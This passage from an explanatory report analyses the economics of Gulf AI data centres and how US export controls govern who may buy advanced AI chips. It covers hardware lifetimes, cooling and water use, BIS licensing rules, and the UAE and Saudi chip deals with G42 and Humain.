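The Gulf's real advantage could also be cheap capital. Each percentage point off the cost of capital saves about $220 million a year, so accepting a return of 6 per cent instead of 8 saves more than cutting the price of electricity by four cents per kilowatt-hour. But if a sovereign wealth fund accepts the lower return, the country's citizens pay for the saving.

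American companies need more outside money than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow or sell shares, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading laboratories. Gulf money is therefore welcome but replaceable. A large supply of power that is ready when the chips arrive is harder to find, and is probably the Gulf states' stronger advantage.

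### How long do the chips last?

The useful life of AI hardware is the most important number in the cost model and the most disputed. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over roughly five or six years in their accounts. Brightman, a critic whose analysis Fortune (2026) reported, thinks the hardware's real life is about three years. He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its share of the purchase price and the cost of capital.

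The investor Michael Burry takes a similar view. He estimated that if the big cloud companies assumed their chips last two to three years, their reported profits could fall by more than $176 billion over several years from 2026, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because they have seen the chips stay in use that long. The companies themselves disagree. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

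SiliconANGLE argues that chips stay useful for longer because those no longer good enough to train leading models can do other work, such as running AI agents or adapting existing models. It expects the industry to settle on a useful life of five years.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brightman's test is the right one for deciding whether to buy a chip. After the purchase, that money is already spent, so it makes sense to keep the chip running as long as it earns more than its power and upkeep cost. A chip that is a bad investment after three years can therefore still be worth running after seven.

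An important exception is a site with no spare power, where an old chip takes up electricity that a new one could use better, so the owner may replace it early. Plentiful energy could help the Gulf most here, because a site with power to spare can add new chips and keep the old ones. Keeping the hardware for seven years instead of five would save $1.7 billion a year, nearly five times the saving from electricity that is four cents cheaper, but only if customers still want to rent chips that old.

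### A shrinking share of the world's computing

A state that buys chips once and then stops will see its share of the world's computing power fall quickly. If the world's stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fleet that starts with share *s₀* has this share after *t* years:

s(t) = s₀ / gᵗ

With 2.5-fold growth, 5 per cent becomes 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two.

The growth rate is an assumption. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If these sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent purchases make up most of it. As a more direct check, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the stock itself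 grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. Newer chips are better at this work than their raw speed suggests, so an old fleet of chips falls behind faster in the market for agents. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Yearly growth of the world total | Share at the start | After one year | After two years |
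|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (recent chip sales) | 5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for AI agents) | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Five per cent of the world's AI computing power would be an ambitious share for a country other than the United States or China. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, so 5 per cent of them would need 1.5 gigawatts and cost about $66 billion to install at today's prices. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A country with 5 per cent of the total would therefore hold more than a quarter of the computing power outside those two countries.

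To keep a 5 per cent share of computing power, a state would have to keep buying 5 per cent of all new chips. The Middle East Institute projects that the Gulf could install 5 to 10 per cent of new GPUs over a decade, which would therefore require spending every year. That annual spending would grow, though more slowly than the computing power, because newer chips do more for each dollar.

### Why old chips can still do more each year

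An old fleet also becomes more useful in one respect, because AI models need less and less computing to do the same task. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for $0.0004 a question.

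The owner of old chips gets only part of the benefit when the cost of a given level of AI performance falls. Some of the fall comes from better chips and some from companies cutting their prices to compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates these causes from better algorithms, which are the only one of the three that helps a fleet already in place. A better guide to that part is the estimate, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, that the computing needed for a given task halves every eight months. At that rate, an old chip can do about 2.8 times as much of the task after one year and eight times as much after two. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

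Governments with a fixed task gain from this. The health service in the earlier example needed 1,440 GPUs as a fallback for ordinary requests. Two years later, the same requests would need about 180, and the service could use the rest for harder work or keep them in reserve. This also applies to public administration, translation and models for a national language, which need enough chips to do their job but don't need to match a laboratory that has bought a hundred times as many.

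Training a leading model is different because the computing power required grows fivefold a year. A cluster that could train one this year would have about a fifth of the computing power needed next year. A state that wants bargaining strength from its share of the world's computing has the same problem.

Exporters of computing are somewhere in between. If a data centre keeps selling answers of the same quality, within a year its chips produce 2.8 times as many, but the price of each falls 13-fold, so revenue drops by nearly four-fifths. The owner can avoid this by running better models and charging more for them, as long as those models still run well on the old chips.

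### Who rents the capacity?

The obvious customers for a gigawatt data centre are the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI says they do not use most of the world's AI computing power, but it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a growing share. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it could pay the full yearly cost of about four gigawatt sites. Very few other companies could pay for even one, so the laboratories have a strong position when negotiating rent.

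Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that demand for the chips still exceeds supply, which favours the owners of data centres. An earlier Epoch AI analysis warned that a shortage of computing was likely if trends continued, particularly for AI agents that handle long documents, and that the price of using the best models would rise. A shortage would also make old chips easier to rent out. But the owner of a data centre opening in 2028 needs customers until 2033 to recover the cost of the chips and until 2043 to recover the cost of the buildings, and a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand that far ahead.

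An owner without an anchor tenant cannot save much by switching the machines off. Electricity is the only large cost that stops, so an idle one-gigawatt data centre full of chips still costs about $8.7 billion a year. If the owner has built the data centre and connected it to the grid but not yet bought the chips, waiting costs only about $1.5 billion. It is therefore much safer to build early and buy the chips only once a tenant has signed. The owner can also ask the tenant to buy the chips, so that the tenant bears most of the loss if the chips become obsolete, but the owner then earns only rent and has no claim on the computing power.

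Without a large tenant, a data centre can rent out chips by the hour to many small customers. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus is 2.5 million Nvidia chips, or 500,000 per gigawatt. Each would have to rent for about $2.10 an hour, day and night, to cover the $9.3 billion. If customers rented them only half the time, the price would have to be more than $4. The IndiaAI Mission's average price is about 75 cents, though it offers a mix of chips and the state subsidises users.

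Humain and Together AI are much more optimistic. If all of the $5 billion a year they forecast came from their 250-megawatt site, a gigawatt would earn $20 billion a year, and the owners would cover their costs with the site less than half full. They would have to fill two-thirds of it if the chips lasted only three years. But the forecast is for the first year, when the chips are newest and command the highest price.

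The state's own services could use only a small part of a gigawatt data centre's capacity. Commercial customers would have to use the rest, or taxpayers would have to pay for idle chips.

### Water and cooling in hot climates

A data centre in the Gulf has to release its heat outdoors, where the air can reach 50°C. Cruzes notes that if it does this by evaporating water, a water permit can limit how much computing the site can hold.

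Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the UAE. With evaporative cooling, it would use 20.6 million to 34.3 million litres of water a year. With immersion cooling, in which the servers are submerged in a fluid that does not conduct electricity, it would use 0.57 million litres, 98.3 per cent less than the top of that range.

At the same rate, a full gigawatt with evaporative cooling would use about 26 billion litres of water a year. Each person in the UAE uses more than 500 litres a day, so this would equal the consumption of about 140,000 people. Five gigawatts would use as much as about 700,000 people, in a country of 11 million.

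Syed and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which cooling needs desalinated water, desalination needs energy, and producing that energy creates more emissions. The loop exists, but its effect is fairly small. A modern reverse-osmosis plant uses roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so making 26 billion litres would take about 1 per cent of the electricity that the data centre uses. Older plants that boil seawater need several times more. The water is cheap compared with the chips, costing about $50 million a year even at $2 per cubic metre. The harder problems are having enough desalination plants and deciding who gets the water if one fails.

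Saving water can use more electricity, because chillers that release heat into hot, dry air have to work harder. Syed and colleagues consider two cases, in which a site's total power use is 1.2 or 1.8 times that of its computing equipment. The higher figure is typical of company data centres in hot climates, and a new AI campus should do much better. With Epoch AI's average load, a Gulf site paying four cents less per kilowatt-hour than an American one would save about $270 million a year on electricity in the efficient case, but only about $100 million in the inefficient one.

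Some operators have already dealt with the water problem. XDS Datacentres, for example, uses full immersion cooling in Riyadh and Jeddah, with no water. Emissions from the power supply remain a problem. The UAE gets about 68 per cent of its electricity from gas and 23 per cent from nuclear power. Drawing a gigawatt from its grid all year would emit about 4.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with less than 0.2 million in Sweden, where electricity comes mainly from hydroelectric and nuclear power. A customer with a climate target might well choose Sweden for this reason.

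## How do United States export controls decide who may buy AI chips?

American export controls apply to each sale separately. Before shipping AI chips abroad, an exporter has to check whether the controls cover them, where they are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them. If the sale requires a licence and no exception applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant one. Because a company's ownership can matter more than its location, two buyers in the same city can get different results.

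### What is the chip, and where is it going?

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800 and also cover some slower chips that are fast for their size. The controls still apply when the chips are built into servers, as BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

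The exporter then looks up the destination in the country groups. Group A contains partners of the United States, and group D contains countries of concern. Group D has numbered subgroups for different concerns, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A country can be in several groups. The exporter needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners.

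France is in Country Group A:5. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait are in D:4, a list meant to limit the spread of missiles, so their buyers need licences for AI chips. The UAE was also in D:4 until July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to A:5 but kept the licence requirement for buyers that are not approved entities. In November BIS also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

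### Who is the buyer, and what are the chips for?

Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore or Paris. Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings, advises exporters to identify the ultimate parent before they ship.

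BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions. In 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, factories now need a licence to send these companies the chips they designed.

Other licence requirements depend on how the chips will be used. For example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will help build missiles or, since November 2026, that a data centre will rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These requirements apply even to approved entities in the UAE, according to the Federal Register.

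Finally, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence. The exceptions for advanced chips mostly cover weaker models and chips not meant for data centres, so they rarely apply to a large AI order.

### How does BIS review an application?

BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on license applications, and its regulations specify which outcome, if any, is the default. Reviewers need a reason to refuse an application that has a presumption of approval, while an applicant facing a presumption of denial has to persuade them to make an exception. Applications reviewed case by case have no default outcome.

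In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

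To get this treatment, a sale must not delay any American order, and total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The shipment must also leave from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there first. BIS expected to receive about 100 more applications a year because of the change.

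The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for its own site in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for the difference, and it is hard to justify on security grounds, since American officials could probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

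### One order, three buyers

Suppose an American exporter receives three identical orders for 1,000 H200s in December 2026. None of the buyers is on the Entity List or plans a prohibited use.

| Question | French company in France | Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the controls cover the chip? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the destination require a licence? | No | Yes, because of group D:4 | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
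| Does the parent company require one? | No | No | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Does an exception apply? | Not needed | No | No |
| What happens next? | The exporter ships | BIS reviews the application, and approval is possible but not assured | BIS starts from a presumption of denial |

The result depends on who owns the buyer. If the French company had a Chinese parent, the exporter would need a licence and would probably not get one. If the data centre in Malaysia belonged to Microsoft, the exporter could ship without a licence, because the November rule exempts companies with American headquarters or parents as long as the exporter reports the sale. An exporter could have sold the chips to a Malaysian-owned company without a licence in October but would need one in December.

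### From China to the whole world, and back

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered exports to China. A year later BIS extended them to the other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf states, and introduced the parent company test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) presents the changes as a way to make the 2022 controls more effective. A rule that covered only China could be evaded through its neighbours and trading partners.

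The Biden administration went much further in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists three new licence exceptions and new controls on some AI models. Countries fell into three tiers:

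- The United States and 18 close partners, including France, could buy almost freely.
- Most other countries, including the Gulf states and Malaysia, had a national cap. It was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out.

The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus is due to hold about 500,000 chips, most of them much faster than an H100. A data centre operator in the middle tier could exceed the national cap only if it met American security standards and obtained a special authorisation.

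The caps were never enforced. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that the Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, 48 hours before exporters had to comply. BIS told its officials in a press release not to enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. For another 18 months, American law still formally required a licence or an exception for chips going to France. BIS did not enforce this requirement, but it continued to enforce the older ones for the Gulf.

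BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce, announced in the press release, was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a first step towards a new rule. GAO's finding did not bring back the caps, but it meant that exporters had spent a year relying on an announcement of doubtful legal standing.

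The press release also left some exporters unsure whether the parent company test for the most powerful chips still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into the worldwide requirement that BIS stopped enforcing. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test remained in force. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers had applied all along in every country outside the United States.

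Lawyers called Washington's AI chip guidance a clarification more than a new restriction, while Beijing criticised it (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The distinction did little to help exporters that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia during that year, because the guidance pointed them to the procedure for reporting their own violations. It allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but did not define a bona fide operator.

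BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide licence requirement and the rest of the tier system from the regulations on 19 November 2026. Licences again depend on the country groups, the five added countries and the parent company. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the rule could still change.

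### How can anyone plan for ten years?

If chips last about five years, an investor with a ten-year plan has to buy them at least twice. A licence usually lasts four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke it sooner. A state that wants to keep its share of the world's computing has to buy chips every year, so it repeatedly needs US approval.

If each application had an 80 per cent chance of success and the decisions were independent, an investor who applied twice would have a 64 per cent chance of getting both licences, and one who applied every year for ten years would have an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten. In practice, the decisions are linked. A government on good terms with Washington will probably get most of its licences, and one that falls out of favour could be refused several in a row, just when it needs to replace its chips. Delays are also expensive, because a finished one-gigawatt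 site with no chips costs its owner about $1.5 billion a year on the earlier cost figures.

Investors also get little warning of rule changes. American law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish proposed rules for comment, and the January, July and November 2026 rules all took effect within days of becoming public. G42's approval to receive chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five named in November after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. An investor in India or Kenya therefore cannot assume that today's rules will last until a data centre is finished.

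According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. The November rule narrowed that position after 17 years and gave data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

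Investors can't always tell whom to persuade. BIS announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so good relations with BIS may not be enough.

### Why do officials want so much discretion?

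Officials have good reasons to avoid fixed promises. Chips improve so quickly that a limit written for one generation soon becomes too strict or too loose. The Diffusion Rule set its cap in total processing performance (TPP), so a country would have reached the cap with fewer chips as newer ones delivered more TPP for the same money and power. Officials may also have intelligence about a buyer that they cannot publish, and they can respond to diversion faster by refusing a licence than by rewriting a regulation.

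Case-by-case licensing also gives Washington leverage in negotiations. A Gulf government has to ask for chips, whereas it would have had a published allowance under the Diffusion Rule, so American officials can request investment, security measures or weaker ties to China in return. The threat of refusal is most effective before the chips arrive, though officials can still withhold the next generation afterwards.

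The same freedom makes American promises less credible. A buyer that cannot count on future licences has more reason to try Chinese chips, even if they are worse, and a lender will ask for a higher return. Each percentage point added to the cost of capital raises the annual cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity by about $220 million. Case-by-case decisions also leave more room for favouritism than a published cap does, which makes conflicts of interest like the one over World Liberty Financial harder to rule out.

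An investor can reduce the risk by building in stages and agreeing to buy chips only after the licence arrives. Renting the site to an American company may help even more, because in Malaysia and the other four countries added in November, local buyers need a licence but American-owned ones do not. Foreign investors therefore have a strong reason to pay for the buildings and let American companies own the chips.

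## What did the UAE and Saudi Arabia give, and get, for access to chips?

The UAE gave up Chinese suppliers, promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, agreed to American monitoring of its data centres and supported the American side in the war with Iran. In return, since July 2026 a short list of buyers can import advanced AI chips without a licence, though the two Emirati companies on the list may lose this right in April 2027. Saudi Arabia kept more of its Chinese ties and still has to apply for licences. Yet in November 2025 the two countries' AI companies received identical permissions on the same day, so it is hard to tell which of the Emirati concessions mattered.

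### G42 changes suppliers

Until 2023 G42 bought servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei. American security officials had warned the company that they feared China was using its ties with G42 for espionage. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would phase out Huawei and said of its Chinese AI partners, "they're not leaders in this domain" (Fortune, 2023). If he meant it, G42 was giving up suppliers it considered second-best. But it also lost bargaining power, because it could no longer credibly threaten to buy Chinese equipment when Washington delayed a licence.

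Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 moved some of its computing to Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft the right to audit how it used Microsoft's technology. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. G42 also got better access to American technology, including licences for some Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would cut its Chinese ties completely.

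### A campus mainly for American companies

The US and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a 5-gigawatt computing campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Under the terms announced by the US Department of Commerce, the campus's computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and the UAE must prevent diversion of the chips and check who uses them. The campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full size, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

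Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is paying for the buildings (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, 2025), and its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), G42 is likely to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. If so, G42 bears the loss when the chips become obsolete, unless its contract with OpenAI passes the loss on.

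Bloomberg described a proposed agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). The whole campus needs about 2.5 million chips, which would take five years to import at that rate.

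The permissions came more slowly. In October 2025 the United States approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to matching investments in the United States. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the safeguards G42 already had:

- It used only Western hardware and kept the computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras.
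- It screened customers, staff and visitors, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work in its data centres.
- It monitored computing loads for signs that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

Since these measures already met industry standards, G42 had few improvements left to offer. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that the delay was due to the administration's lack of "bandwidth". She thought the Saudi deals were moving even more slowly.

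### The first 35,000 chips

On 19 November 2025, both G42 and Humain received permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

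Large clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, so 35,000 GPUs would cost about $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion. At the planned 500 chips per megawatt, they would use only about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first 200. Oracle's licences or a later permission would have to cover the rest of the chips.

G42 soon made another concession. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build what he called a common operating picture. According to TNW, which cites the business news site AGBI, this system lets American officials check that nobody is using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said it might spread to the other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

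### What does the July 2026 rule allow?

After the war with Iran began, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly about chips, the Wall Street Journal reported. The rule that BIS issued on 10 July goes well beyond the November permission, because it sets no limit on the number of chips. An exporter still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user is an approved entity. The text in the Federal Register lists three kinds:

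- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42, including its cloud company, and Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Their approval has no expiry date.

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. A ministry can therefore import chips for its own data centre without a licence, while Abu Dhabi's state-controlled power company, TAQA, would need one for the same chips. This keeps the exemption from spreading through an economy where the state owns many companies.

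MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not an approved entity, so its purchases still need licences, but BIS says it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX. That statement appears in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulations themselves, so it gives MGX no clear legal right. BIS does not explain why it singled out MGX.

Government agencies and the eight American companies can use a licence exception to import computing equipment and many other controlled goods, including thermal cameras for guarding data centres. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that G42 and Core42 can import only computing equipment this way. The rule automatically covers subsidiaries of the American companies but does not mention Khazna, which probably matters little if Khazna only provides the buildings.

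Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. Anthropic, for example, is not on it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on each application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS expects the whole rule to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

BIS justifies the rule by citing the UAE's controls on sensitive goods, its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), and its direct investment in the United States, which BIS puts at more than $1 trillion. That figure is hard to believe for direct investment, because it would put the UAE ahead of Japan, the largest direct investor in official American statistics, with about $800 billion. BIS may have included shares, bonds, or money that the UAE has only promised.

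### What would make G42 an American company?

According to the introduction to the rule, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the rule's text gives 6 April, as does Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, which counts 270 days from 10 July.

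BIS does not define "U.S. companies". Three readings seem possible:

- A company registered in the United States, which G42 could probably arrange in weeks.
- A company with its headquarters there, which is how Morrison Foerster reads the phrase. G42 would have to move its management, or at least part of it.
- A company that Americans control, which would require Abu Dhabi to sell a majority of the shares.

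The headquarters reading fits best with the rest of the rule, which repeatedly calls the eight approved American firms "U.S.-headquartered". But BIS normally also looks at a buyer's ultimate parent. If G42 moved its head office to Texas but stayed under Abu Dhabi's control, BIS might well object that nothing important had changed.

The introduction and the regulation also differ. The regulation ends the approval automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American by then. G42 would therefore be wise to get a written answer from BIS before it sells anything.

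G42 seems to be preparing for the strictest reading. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, according to Bloomberg, its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, so selling another minority stake might not change much.

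American ownership would be less safe than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it is attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing, but BIS can take any company off the list by changing the rule, and an American owner could lose interest in Abu Dhabi. G42 would not necessarily lose the chips if it missed the deadline, because it could apply to stay on the list or seek ordinary licences, as Humain does now. It would lose certainty, which is valuable to a company planning several more gigawatts.

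### Saudi Arabia orders more than it can import

Humain's plans have grown much faster than its permissions. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand GPUs, starting with 18,000 GB300s. By November the plan was for up to 600,000 GPUs in three years. Humain announced this plan on the day it received permission for 35,000 GPUs, about 6 per cent of the total. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* notes that the total includes GPUs for sites in the United States, which need no export licence.

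Two other announcements that day involved American companies. Humain and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to develop data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of at least 500 megawatts. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud business would install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain had also agreed to use AMD chips for 500 megawatts of capacity, in a $10 billion deal, and Qualcomm chips for another 200 megawatts. It is unclear how much these plans overlap, so adding them up would probably count some capacity twice.

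The next Nvidia order was much smaller. In October 2026 Humain announced a programme of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the programme starts with Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2026 and continues with the newer Vera Rubin chips in 2027.

These 27,000 chips would fit within the November permission on their own, but adding the 18,000 in Humain's first cluster brings the total to 45,000, which is 10,000 over the limit. Commerce also counts chips in GB300 equivalents, so the more powerful Vera Rubin chips should use up the allowance faster. Humain will therefore probably need another licence to finish the programme, unless it already has one or its American customer provides one.

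### How much is running?

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Some of Humain's projects may overlap.

| Project | Announced | American permission for chips | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | No licence for approved entities; others must apply | None |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1 GW, with 200 MW first | No licence for G42, OpenAI or Oracle | None; first 200 MW built and in testing |
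| Humain's Nvidia plan | Up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in Saudi Arabia (November 2025) | No total disclosed |
| Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 | About 27,000 GPUs, 84 MW | Licence needed | First chips due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain and xAI | At least 500 MW | Licence needed | No figure disclosed |
| Humain and AMD | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Licence needed | Some chips in use; size not disclosed |
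| Oxagon campus, Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Licence needed | None; first 100 MW under construction |

Stargate UAE is close to its original schedule, and a delay of a few months is modest for a project built partly during a war. In May 2025, its first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. That December, the head of Mubadala, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). By June 2026 the target was again the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. On 8 December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning, the testing of equipment before customers use it, was starting.

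The remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE are much less certain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028 and will cost about $38 billion in total, compared with $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. Another Khazna data centre, a 100-megawatt site in the smaller emirate of Ajman, is more than a year late, which gives some reason for caution. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was preparing to hand it over in December.

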